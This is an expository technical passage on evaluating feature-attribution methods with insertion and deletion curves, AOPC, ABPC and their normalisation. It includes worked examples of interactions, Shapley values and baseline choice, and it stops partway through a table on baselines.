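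In the paper that introduced RISE, the deletion and insertion tests ranked four methods in the same order. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, LIME 0.122 and 0.694, Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677, and a sliding window that hides one square at a time 0.142 and 0.662. Both tests gave the same order on VGG16, another image network. But the two tests can disagree. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) shows four heatmaps of one photograph for one network, where deletion ranks Guided Integrated Gradients first and insertion ranks Blur Integrated Gradients first.

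### Class scores and agreement with the original prediction

*OrdShap* distinguishes insertion from inclusion by what each measures. Insertion and deletion track the model's output, while inclusion and exclusion track how often the model's prediction on the partial input matches its prediction on the full input.

Agreement and the insertion curve differ in how they treat a partial recovery. Like accuracy, agreement depends only on which class comes first, while the insertion curve follows every change in the probability. Averaging over a test set does not distinguish them, because an evaluator can also average the insertion curves of 1,000 images, and the area under the average curve equals the average of the 1,000 areas.

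The class score can rise above its value for the whole input if the features still missing are evidence against the class, and this increases the insertion area. Agreement can't exceed 100%, and the whole input reaches 100% by definition when the same model makes both predictions.

*OrdShap* directly compares inclusion and exclusion with insertion and deletion on five models, four for hospital records and one for film reviews, using 200 test samples for each. It scores six attribution methods and a random ordering by the areas under all four curves. On every model, the method with the best inclusion score also had the best insertion score, and the method with the best exclusion score also had the best deletion score. On the film reviews, all seven ranked in the same order by inclusion and by insertion.

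The choice of measure had a larger effect on the spread of the scores. On one model that predicted length of stay in hospital, exclusion scores ran from 0.573 to 0.821, while deletion scores ran only from 0.597 to 0.661. A gap of 0.05 therefore covers most of the deletion range but only about a fifth of the exclusion range. Because *OrdShap* is about the effect of position, its experiments also shuffled the features at each step, so the numbers don't carry over exactly to the standard tests.

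On the film reviews, the leading method depended on whether features were added or removed. The method that *OrdShap* proposes led on inclusion, with 0.866 to KernelSHAP's 0.863. KernelSHAP led on exclusion, where lower scores are better, with 0.766 to 0.779. Both gaps are smaller than the standard errors, so this is weak evidence that the two measures disagree, though there are good reasons to expect them to.

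### Adding from the top and removing from the bottom

Suppose an evaluator uses one baseline throughout and removes the least relevant features first. After $k$ steps, the top $d-k$ features remain, and the output is $v(T_{d-k}) = I(d-k)$. This removal curve is the insertion curve read from right to left, so it has the same area. Sufficiency is therefore a form of insertion test. It equals the full output minus the average height of the insertion curve before the last feature is added.

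Removing the most relevant features first is a different test from adding them first. The top-ranked feature is in every partial input on the insertion curve and in none on the deletion curve, so the two curves share only the empty input and the whole input.

The deletion area of a ranking equals the insertion area of the reversed ranking, because removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order leaves the same sets as adding 4, 3, 2 and 1. Edin and colleagues similarly note that, for text, the best possible sufficiency score is the worst possible comprehensiveness score, and vice versa. An evaluator who reports both areas therefore measures how fast the output rises when features are added in ranked order and how slowly it rises when they are added in reverse.

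There is one case in which the tests must agree. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the output whatever else is present, then

$$v(T_k) + v(N \setminus T_k) = v(N) + v(\emptyset)$$

at every step, and the two areas also add up to $v(N) + v(\emptyset)$. The linear model with coefficients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 is an example. Its best ranking has an insertion area of 0.625 and a deletion area of 0.375, which sum to 1, and any ranking that gains on one test gains equally on the other. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* criticises pixel flipping for assuming that features can be decoupled in this way. When they can't, adding and removing measure different things.

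These equalities also hold only when the curves use the same baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image and end deletion at a constant-valued image, so neither curve is the reverse of the other for any ranking.

### A deletion curve that keeps the top features

Møller and colleagues state that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area if both curves use the same masking. This follows from their unusual definition of deletion, so it doesn't contradict the argument above. Their text describes removing the most relevant features first, but their formula keeps the top $d-i$ features after $i$ steps, so it removes the least relevant first. This produces the insertion curve in reverse order. The formula then subtracts the result from one, which is why the two areas sum to one.

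The usual deletion test doesn't obey the identity unless the features contribute separately. Møller and colleagues cite the equivalence to argue that their analysis also covers the deletion area. But they train their network by showing the model the top-ranked features and masking the rest in one of three ways, which optimises insertion. Good performance on the usual deletion test is therefore an empirical result, not a consequence of the derivation.

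### When features are redundant

The disagreement is easiest to see in a model with duplicate evidence. Edin and colleagues use a function built from two "or" operations, equivalent to

$$f(x) = 0.7\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\max(x_3, x_4),$$

where every feature is either 0 or 1. The first term contributes 0.7 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, and having both adds nothing more. The input is $(1,1,1,1)$ and the baseline is 0. Consider one ranking that takes a feature from each pair before returning for the duplicates, and another that takes the whole first pair before the second.

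| Test | Order | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.80** |
| Add | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.725 |
| Remove | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Remove | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | **0.525** |

When features are added, the order 1, 3, 2, 4 scores best, because the first two features restore the full output. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 scores best when features are removed, because the output falls only after both members of a pair are removed. No ranking of these four features is best on both tests. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 also breaks the identity in Møller and colleagues, since its insertion area is 0.725 but one minus its usual deletion area is 0.475.

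Inclusion tests whether the top features are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. Suppose the function is a lender's model, the first pair is an applicant's postcode and nearest bank branch, and the second pair is salary and tax paid. Someone who wants to justify the decision with two facts should pick the postcode and the salary, and inclusion rewards a ranking that puts those two first. Someone who wants to stop the model from using location has to remove both the postcode and the branch, and deletion rewards a ranking that puts those two together.

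An exact attribution can still score worse than another on one of the tests. The exact Shapley values in this example are 0.35 for each feature in the first pair and 0.15 for each in the second, so they rank the first pair on top. That ranking has the best possible deletion area, but its inclusion area of 0.725 is below 0.80. An estimation error that moved feature 3 above feature 2 would improve the inclusion score and worsen the deletion score. Such errors may partly explain why, in the FastSHAP study, KernelSHAP-S scored best on inclusion and FastSHAP scored best on exclusion, although both estimate Shapley values.

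If "and" replaces "or", the ranking that scores better on each test switches. Each pair then contributes only when both of its members are present, as two halves of a word might. When features are added, 1, 2, 3, 4 now scores better, with an area of 0.475 against 0.30, because one member of a pair contributes nothing alone. When features are removed, 1, 3, 2, 4 scores better, with an area of 0.20 against 0.275, because removing one member of each pair is enough to bring the output to zero. Real networks probably contain both kinds of interaction, so an evaluator can't tell in advance which ranking will score better on a test.

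### The area between the removal curves

Samek and colleagues combine the two orders of removal in an appendix on evaluating perturbation methods. They call the result the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC):

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\bigr) \Bigr\rangle.$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, LeRF and MoRF stand for least and most relevant first, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A good ranking keeps the LeRF curve high and makes the MoRF curve drop quickly, so a larger gap between the curves is better. This difference was later named symmetric relevance gain.

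If the evaluator removes every feature and uses one baseline, ABPC equals the difference between the areas, insertion minus deletion, multiplied by $L/(L+1)$. Reversing a ranking then reverses the sign of its ABPC. A random ordering is equally likely to be any ranking or its reverse, so its expected ABPC is zero, a natural reference point that neither area has alone.

The equality fails if removal stops early. A LeRF curve that stops after removing 100 patches, about 16% of the image, shows only that the model can do without the lowest-ranked regions. It doesn't include the inputs that contain only the top tenth of the image, which matter most to someone who wants a short explanation.

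A single difference also doesn't show which test a ranking did well on. In the "or" example, ABPC is 0.16 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0.08 for 1, 3, 2, 4, so the same order scores better as under deletion. In the "and" example the values are again 0.16 and 0.08, but there the result agrees with insertion.

Møller and colleagues report insertion minus deletion as their main faithfulness score. Averaged over four image classifiers, their trained network scored 0.494 and RISE scored 0.422. Like Petsiuk and colleagues, they use a blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, so a random ordering may not score zero. Their table of nine methods doesn't include a random ordering.

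### Sharp and diffuse heatmaps

Some attribution methods do consistently better on one test. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, propose a method that hides random patches of an image and uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the model's output depends on whether each patch is visible. They compared it with ten other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, with a black baseline for both tests.

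RISE had the best insertion score on all four networks, but HSIC had a better deletion score than RISE on all four. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.554 for insertion and 0.114 for deletion, while the more accurate version of HSIC scored 0.481 and 0.105. The two metrics differed even more in how they ranked integrated gradients. On EfficientNet, it had the best deletion score of the twelve entries, 0.078, but only the seventh-best insertion score, 0.248, compared with 0.439 for RISE.

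Novello and colleagues suggest that the shape of the heatmaps explains the difference. RISE produces diffuse maps and HSIC produces sharper ones. A sharp map concentrates its top ranks on the most important region, so deletion destroys that region quickly. A diffuse map brings in secondary evidence early, which helps when the starting image is black and the classifier has little other evidence. Similarly, in the "or" example, the order that scores better on inclusion spreads its top ranks over both pairs, while the order that scores better on deletion concentrates them on one.

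They then varied the sharpness within a single method. HSIC divides the image into a grid, and a finer grid gives a sharper map. On 1,000 photographs and the network MobileNetV2, averaged over 27 runs, the scores moved in opposite directions:

| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

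This is better evidence than the comparison between methods, which differ in much more than sharpness. It is still confounded, because a finer grid has more patches to score and the individual scores may be noisier. Noise could account for some of the fall in insertion, but it is less likely to explain the improvement in deletion, since a noisier ranking should normally do worse on both tests. Insertion fell by about 15% and deletion improved by about 7%, so an evaluator who chose the grid by insertion minus deletion would pick the coarsest of the three.

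## What determines the size of the area

The area under an insertion curve depends on the ranking being tested, the model's output at the two ends of the curve, and how the model combines its features. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) separate these influences in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, using a formula that takes only addition and subtraction to derive. They focus mainly on regression models, which predict a quantity such as a house price, but the formula works equally well for a class probability. A missing feature takes its baseline value, which can come from another real case, such as a second house, instead of a blank.

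### Main effects and interactions

As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The main effect of feature $i$ is the change it makes on its own, starting from nothing:

$$\Delta_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction of two features is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting both main effects:

$$\Delta_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

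In the review "boring and slow", "boring" alone raises the probability of "negative" by 0.3 and "slow" alone raises it by 0.2. Together they raise it by 0.4 instead of 0.5, so their interaction is −0.1. A negative interaction means the features partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

The interaction $\Delta_u$ of a larger set $u$ is likewise $v(u)$ minus the terms for all the smaller sets inside $u$, starting from $\Delta_\emptyset = v(\emptyset)$. The output for any partial input is then the sum of the terms for every set of features it contains.

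The same terms determine the Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of. For "boring", this is the main effect of 0.3 plus half of −0.1, which equals the 0.25 found earlier by averaging over orders.

### How each term enters the area

Hama and colleagues define the AUC as the sum of the insertion curve's heights, from no features inserted to all $d$. Subtracting half the first height and half the last, then dividing by $d$, gives the trapezoid area used so far. The conversion is the same for every ranking, so it doesn't change which ranking scores best.

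Let $\lceil u \rceil$ be the position in the ranking of the last-ranked member of $u$. The term $\Delta_u$ contributes nothing until that feature arrives, and from then on it is part of every height. There are $d - \lceil u \rceil + 1$ such heights, so

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{u} \bigl(d - \lceil u \rceil + 1\bigr)\,\Delta_u.$$

The sum runs over all sets of features. For the empty set, $\lceil \emptyset \rceil = 0$, so the starting output counts in all $d+1$ heights. For the review in the order "boring", "slow", "and", the terms are:

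| Term | Size | Arrives at step | Heights it counts in | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting output | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| "boring" | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| "slow" | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "boring" with "slow" | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |

They add up to 3.1, the sum of the heights 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Almost two thirds of the total comes from the starting output, which does not depend on the ranking.

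The formula also shows that a ranking scores higher if it puts large main effects early. The members of a positive interaction should all come early too, because the interaction adds nothing until all of them are included. With a negative interaction, the score is higher if at least one member is left until late, which is why insertion favoured spreading the top ranks over both pairs in the example of redundant features.

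In deletion, by contrast, an interaction disappears as soon as the evaluator removes its first-ranked member, so it counts in $\lfloor u \rfloor$ heights, where $\lfloor u \rfloor$ is that member's position. A single feature is both the first-ranked and the last-ranked member of its own set, so only interactions can make insertion and deletion favor different rankings.

### When the Shapley order is best

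In an additive model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the output and every interaction is zero. If $\Delta_{(j)}$ is the main effect of the feature ranked $j$th, the formula reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = (d+1)\,v(\emptyset) + d\,\Delta_{(1)} + (d-1)\,\Delta_{(2)} + \dots + 1\,\Delta_{(d)}.$$

The weights fall by one at each position, so the sum is largest when the effects run from largest to smallest. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the AUC by the difference between their effects. Because there are no interactions to divide among the features here, each feature's Shapley value equals its main effect, and ranking by Shapley value gives the best possible AUC.

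Hama and colleagues extend this result to any strictly increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of the features to get log-odds and then converts the log-odds into a probability. The conversion is nonlinear, so it creates interactions. Suppose the log-odds start at −1, the first feature adds 2 and the second adds 1. The probability starts at 0.27 and rises to 0.73 with the first feature alone, 0.50 with the second alone and 0.88 with both. The main effects are 0.46 and 0.23, which sum to 0.69, but the total rise is 0.61, so the interaction is −0.08.

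These interactions don't affect which order is best. After $k$ steps, the log-odds are the starting value plus the contributions of the top $k$ features, so they are as large as possible when features are ranked from largest to smallest contribution. Because the probability rises with the log-odds, this ranking's inclusion curve is at least as high as any other's at every step. By the same argument, this ranking gives the lowest deletion curve. Shapley values give the same ranking, since adding a feature with a larger contribution to any set raises the output at least as much as adding one with a smaller contribution. Integrated gradients also gives this ranking when the function is differentiable.

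The result covers loglinear models and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. Deep networks rarely have this form, so the result does not guarantee the same for them.

It also depends on fixed baseline values. Kwon and Zou instead average the prediction over the values that the missing features are likely to take, given the known ones. When features are correlated, each one carries information about the others, so even a linear model has interactions. In one of their examples, $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. At the point $(1, -2)$ the full prediction is −0.5. Given only the first feature, the expected value of the second is 0.6 and the prediction is 2.1, an error of 2.6. Given only the second, the expected value of the first is −1.2 and the prediction is −3.8, an error of 3.3. The first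 feature alone gives the closer prediction, but the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so ranking by absolute value puts the second feature first.

The loss can be large. In a simulation with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the Shapley order gave an average area of 1.65 under the recovery error curve. Kwon and Zou reduced it to 0.77 with a weighted version of the Shapley value, though they chose the weights to minimise this area.

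### A three-feature counterexample

Hama and colleagues also construct a case with fixed baseline values in which the Shapley order is not the best. Three features have main effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the only interaction is between the first two. Let that interaction be −1.5 and let the output start at 0. Sharing the interaction equally gives Shapley values of

$$\phi_1 = 3 - 0.75 = 2.25, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 - 0.75 = 1.25, \qquad \phi_3 = 1.$$

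The Shapley order is therefore 1, 2, 3, but the order 1, 3, 2 has a larger AUC:

| Order | 0 shown | 1 shown | 2 shown | 3 shown | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | **11.5** |

Feature 2 adds 2 if it comes before feature 1 and 0.5 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. But once feature 1 is ranked first, feature 2 adds only 0.5, while feature 3 adds 1. In general, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of $2^{d-1}$ increments, while the AUC of a given ranking uses just one of them.

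The same reversal happens for any interaction between −2 and −1. If the interaction is above −1, the Shapley order has the larger AUC of the two. If it is between −4 and −2, the Shapley order changes to 1, 3, 2. A counterexample needs at least three features.

Hama and colleagues regard neither the Shapley value nor the AUC as mistaken, because the two are defined differently and weight interactions differently. Deletion happens to agree with the Shapley values in this example. Removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves outputs of 4.5, 3, 1 and 0, and no other order gives a smaller total.

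### Random orderings and the straight line

Probabilities in image classification often start near zero on an empty image and end near one. In regression, neither end needs to be near zero, and the two can be almost equal. Hama and colleagues therefore draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and measure the area between the curve and that line:

$$\text{ABC} = \text{AUC} - \frac{d+1}{2}\bigl(v(\emptyset) + v(N)\bigr).$$

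The area between the curves (ABC) compares a curve with the straight line joining its endpoints. For inclusion, ABC is the area below the curve and above the line, so it is negative if the curve lies mostly below the line. For deletion, it is the area below the line and above the curve, so a larger value is better on both tests. ABC has the same units as the output, and dividing it by the number of features, $d$, gives the average distance between the curve and the line.

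It would be convenient if a random ordering always scored zero, but this holds only without interactions. A single feature is on average halfway down a random ordering, at position $(d+1)/2$. The later member of a pair is on average two thirds of the way down, and the last member of a set of three is three quarters of the way down. For a set of $|u|$ features, the expected last position is $|u|(d+1)/(|u|+1)$. Putting this into the AUC formula gives

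$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ABC}] = \frac{d+1}{2} \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} \frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u.$$

The fraction is 0 for single features, −1/3 for pairs and −1/2 for sets of three. Negative interactions therefore raise the average random curve above the line, and positive ones pull it below. In the three-feature example, the expected ABC is $2 \times (-\tfrac{1}{3}) \times (-1.5) = 1$. This matches the difference between the average AUC of the six possible orders, which is 10, and the area under the line, which is 9.

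Interactions between features can change the area for a random ordering more than choosing a good ranking does. The four-feature linear model, the "or" model and the "and" model all go from 0 to 1, but a random ordering has an expected trapezoid area of 0.50 on the linear model, 0.71 on "or" and 0.29 on "and". The best ranking on the "and" model has an area of 0.475, which is below the 0.71 expected from a random ordering on the "or" model.

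For deletion, interactions have exactly the opposite effect on a random ordering, so the expected sum of the two ABCs is zero whatever the interactions. Hama and colleagues suggest using this sum when the two tests disagree.

### House prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues tried the measure on two neural networks. One predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of them yes-or-no facts about the property. For each of 391 houses, they found the 20 most similar houses that differed from it in at least 12 features, and used the one whose predicted price differed most as the baseline. The other network predicts the combined mass of two electrons produced in a collision at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, from 16 measurements of their energy, momentum and charge. For each of 2,000 collisions, they chose a baseline collision in a similar way, except that all 16 features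 had to differ.

The comparison includes DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network, and input × gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The table gives the mean ABC, in units of 10 million rupees for houses and gigaelectronvolts (GeV) for collisions.

| Ranking | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
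|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | **0.628** | 0.423 | **18.54** | **16.75** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.29 | 16.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | **0.425** | 18.12 | 16.65 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.32 | 15.85 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.62 | 7.94 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.31 | 0.23 |
| Random ordering | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

KernelSHAP scores 0.628 on houses, so its curve is on average about 165,000 rupees above the straight line. It leads on three of the four tests and ties with two other methods on the fourth. Integrated gradients does nearly as well with much less computation. On houses, it used 500 points along a line for each prediction, while KernelSHAP used 120,000 samples.

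Gradient saliency does no better than a random ordering on most of the tests. It doesn't use the comparison case, so it doesn't account for whether switching to that case raises or lowers a feature's value. For example, if a larger floor area raises the price but the comparison house is smaller, the derivative is positive even though switching to the smaller floor area lowers the price.

Comparing methods house by house gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because some houses have a large ABC under every method, and this variation cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's on the same house. For insertion, the average difference between KernelSHAP and integrated gradients is 0.057, with a standard error of 0.007. This gap might look like noise if only the two means were compared, since each has a standard error of about 0.03. For deletion, the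 average difference is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.003, so the two methods are tied.

For the collisions, Hama and colleagues computed the Shapley values exactly, which required the model's output on all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations of features. Those outputs would also have been enough to find the best possible ordering for each collision. Without the areas for those orderings, it's unclear whether 18.54 is close to the maximum.

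Hama and colleagues then repeated the collision test with two other baselines. When they paired collisions at random, a random ordering scored 3.80 for insertion and −3.80 for deletion. When they used the average collision as the baseline, it scored 4.24 and −4.32. Each pair of scores adds up to nearly zero, as the formula predicts, but neither score is close to zero alone. With random pairs, KernelSHAP scored 30.39 for insertion and 11.81 for deletion, and the gap for a random ordering is about two fifths as large. They attribute the imbalance to the range of the predictions. A mass can't be negative, which limits how far a deletion curve can fall below the line, while a few very high predictions let an insertion curve rise further above it.

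One of the random pairs had an insertion ABC of more than 150 GeV. Hama and colleagues traced it to the network's extreme response to an artificial mixture of the two collisions. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients correctly identified the features that triggered this response. The ranking was therefore faithful to the network, but the score was so large because of an input that could hardly occur in nature.

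### Curves that end too high

The ends of a curve can also be so close together that there is little change to measure. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) study networks that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of 512 DNA letters. They delete a letter by replacing it with N, the code for an unknown letter. With every letter replaced, the network for the protein MAX gives a binding probability of 0.032, so its deletion curve can fall a long way. The network for CTCF still predicts binding, with a probability of 0.596.

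The CTCF curve drops from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 deletions, rises to 0.767 after 128 and then falls to 0.596. Han and Kim conclude that the string of Ns itself acts as evidence for binding, so masking replaces one signal with another. The first 32 deletions lowered the prediction more when the letters were chosen at random (to 0.401) than when they were the top-ranked ones (to 0.555).

Subtracting a straight line would correct for the high floor but not for the rise in the middle. Han and Kim recommend running the model once on a fully masked input before computing any attributions. If the output is still above the decision threshold, they don't regard the area as a measure of faithfulness.

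### How the model limits the score

Two correct attributions can get different scores because they explain different models. Edin and colleagues show this with the four-feature linear model, whose coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and a second linear model with coefficients 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models return 1 when every feature is present. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, the coefficients are the correct attribution, so the correct ranking is known.

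Removing the features one by one from the top of that ranking lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0. The average drop, called comprehensiveness, is 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The second model does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but they argue that it needs its own measure and shouldn't count as faithfulness.

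Interactions also move the limits. For the two linear models, the correct ranking gives the highest AOPC and its reverse gives the lowest. For the "or" and "and" models, Edin and colleagues found the limits by trying every ordering of the features:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear, weight concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| "Or" | 0.325 | 0.60 |
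| "And" | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.60 is the best possible score for the "or" model but is below the worst possible score for the "and" model. These limits can't be inferred from the nominal range of comprehensiveness, which is −1 to 1 when the output is a probability.

The limits differ as much between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

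The area also depends on the length of the input. Suppose a model's output depends on a single word and drops by 1 when that word is removed, but the attribution ranks the word fifth. In a ten-word text, the output is unchanged for four steps and lower for the other six, so the AOPC is 0.60. In a 100-word text, the same mistake gives an AOPC of 0.96. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret documents, removes an equal percentage of the features at each step, so every document has the same number of steps. This lets an evaluator average the curves, but the same ranking mistake still lowers the score less in a longer document.

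The deletion area can also depend on how a model splits its input into tokens. Han and Kim compared two DNA models, HyenaDNA, which reads one letter at a time, and DNABERT-2, which groups letters into longer tokens. Replacing letters with N breaks up DNABERT-2's groups. A stretch of 512 letters takes about 112 tokens on average when intact, but 253 when 100 of the letters are replaced. HyenaDNA uses 513 tokens however many are replaced. DNABERT-2's deletion area therefore includes the effect of a longer, more fragmented input, and a comparison with HyenaDNA mixes that effect with the effect of the missing evidence.

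### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}.$$

The lower limit is the AOPC of the ordering that reduces the output most slowly, and the upper limit is the AOPC of the ordering that reduces it fastest. (The equation in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but their algorithm subtracts the lower one, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.) The correct attributions for the two linear models now get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible scores.

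The exact version searches every ordering of the words. Twelve words have about 479 million orderings, so Edin and colleagues used this version only on texts of up to 12 words. But the model's output depends only on which words are missing, and twelve words have just 4,096 subsets. An evaluator who stores the output for each subset needs to run the model at most 4,096 times for a 12-word text.

For longer texts, they use beam search, an approach they adapted from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). To find the upper limit, the search goes through these steps:

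1. Try removing each feature on its own and keep the $B$ removals that reduce the output most.
2. Extend each of the $B$ partial orderings by every feature it doesn't yet contain.
3. Add up the drops in output along each extended ordering, and keep the $B$ orderings with the largest totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the orderings include every feature, and take the best one.

A second search keeps the smallest totals to find the lower limit. The number of runs grows with $B$ times the square of the number of features. A text of 100 words with $B = 5$ needs around 50,000 runs, while an ordinary AOPC needs 100. On BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, this took about a minute on one graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. An evaluator can reuse the limits for every attribution method tested on the same model and texts.

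A beam width of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the limits became stable only at a width of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there matter only when they are removed together. Removing one of them alone would change little, so a narrow search would discard that ordering before removing the second. Because the search doesn't try every ordering, it may underestimate the upper limit and overestimate the lower one. If these errors are large enough, a good attribution can score above 1.

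### How normalisation changed the rankings

Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models and compared the rankings before and after normalisation. They measured agreement using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The results for the longer texts are below.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
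|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation generally changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. On AG-News, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness with and without normalisation have little in common. Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across the datasets, but on SNLI the ranking of models by sufficiency didn't change, while the ranking of methods did.

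Normalisation keeps the methods in the same order for one model and one input, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same range. It can still change the order of their average scores across inputs, because dividing by a small range gives more weight to inputs on which all rankings score alike. This probably explains correlations such as 0.81. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary when the only goal is to rank methods on a single model, though they say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

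They do consider it necessary for any comparison between models, even two copies of the same network trained from different random starts. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models, several of which concluded that a particular way of training or designing a model makes its explanations more faithful. Researchers still make such comparisons. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to judge how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. Removing layers may also change the highest and lowest scores that any ranking could get, so a change in the raw scores could come from that shift or from a change in faithfulness.

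Large differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the attribution methods' assumptions less well, such as that features act independently, but they haven't tested this.

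A normalised score of 1 means that no other ordering does better on the test, but the attribution may still be incorrect. In the three-feature counterexample, the insertion AUCs of the six orderings range from 8.5 to 11.5. The exact Shapley values have an AUC of 11, so the same rescaling gives them a normalised score of only 0.83.

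## The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the best order of the features, even in a simple model. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the point $(4, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 4 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3. With the baseline $(3, 0)$, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by only 1, because $x_1$ moves from 4 to 3, while removing $x_2$ still lowers it by 3.

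| Baseline | Removed first | Output after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ | 7, 3, 0 | **3.25** |
| (0, 0) | $x_2$ | 7, 4, 0 | 3.75 |
| (3, 0) | $x_1$ | 7, 6, 3 | 5.50 |
| (3, 0) | $x_2$ | 7, 4, 3 | **4.50** |

A lower deletion area is better, so $x_1$ should be deleted first with one baseline and $x_2$ with the other. The ranking by exact Shapley values reverses in the same way, as the values change from (4, 3) to (1, 3). An evaluator who computes an attribution with one baseline and tests it with the other will therefore give a correct attribution a poor score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) treats the baseline as an important parameter of any faithfulness measure that perturbs the input.

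### What each baseline assumes

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn et al., 2021) classifies baselines by two properties. A baseline is static if every input gets the same replacement values, and dynamic if the values depend on the input. It is deterministic if repeated runs give the same values, and stochastic if the values can differ between runs. A black patch is static and deterministic, while random noise centred on the original values is dynamic and stochastic.

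These properties describe how an evaluator produces the values, but interpreting a curve depends more on the assumption behind the baseline about a missing feature. For each common baseline, that assumption fails in some cases.

| Replacement | Assumption about a missing feature | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Zero means "nothing there" | A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal |
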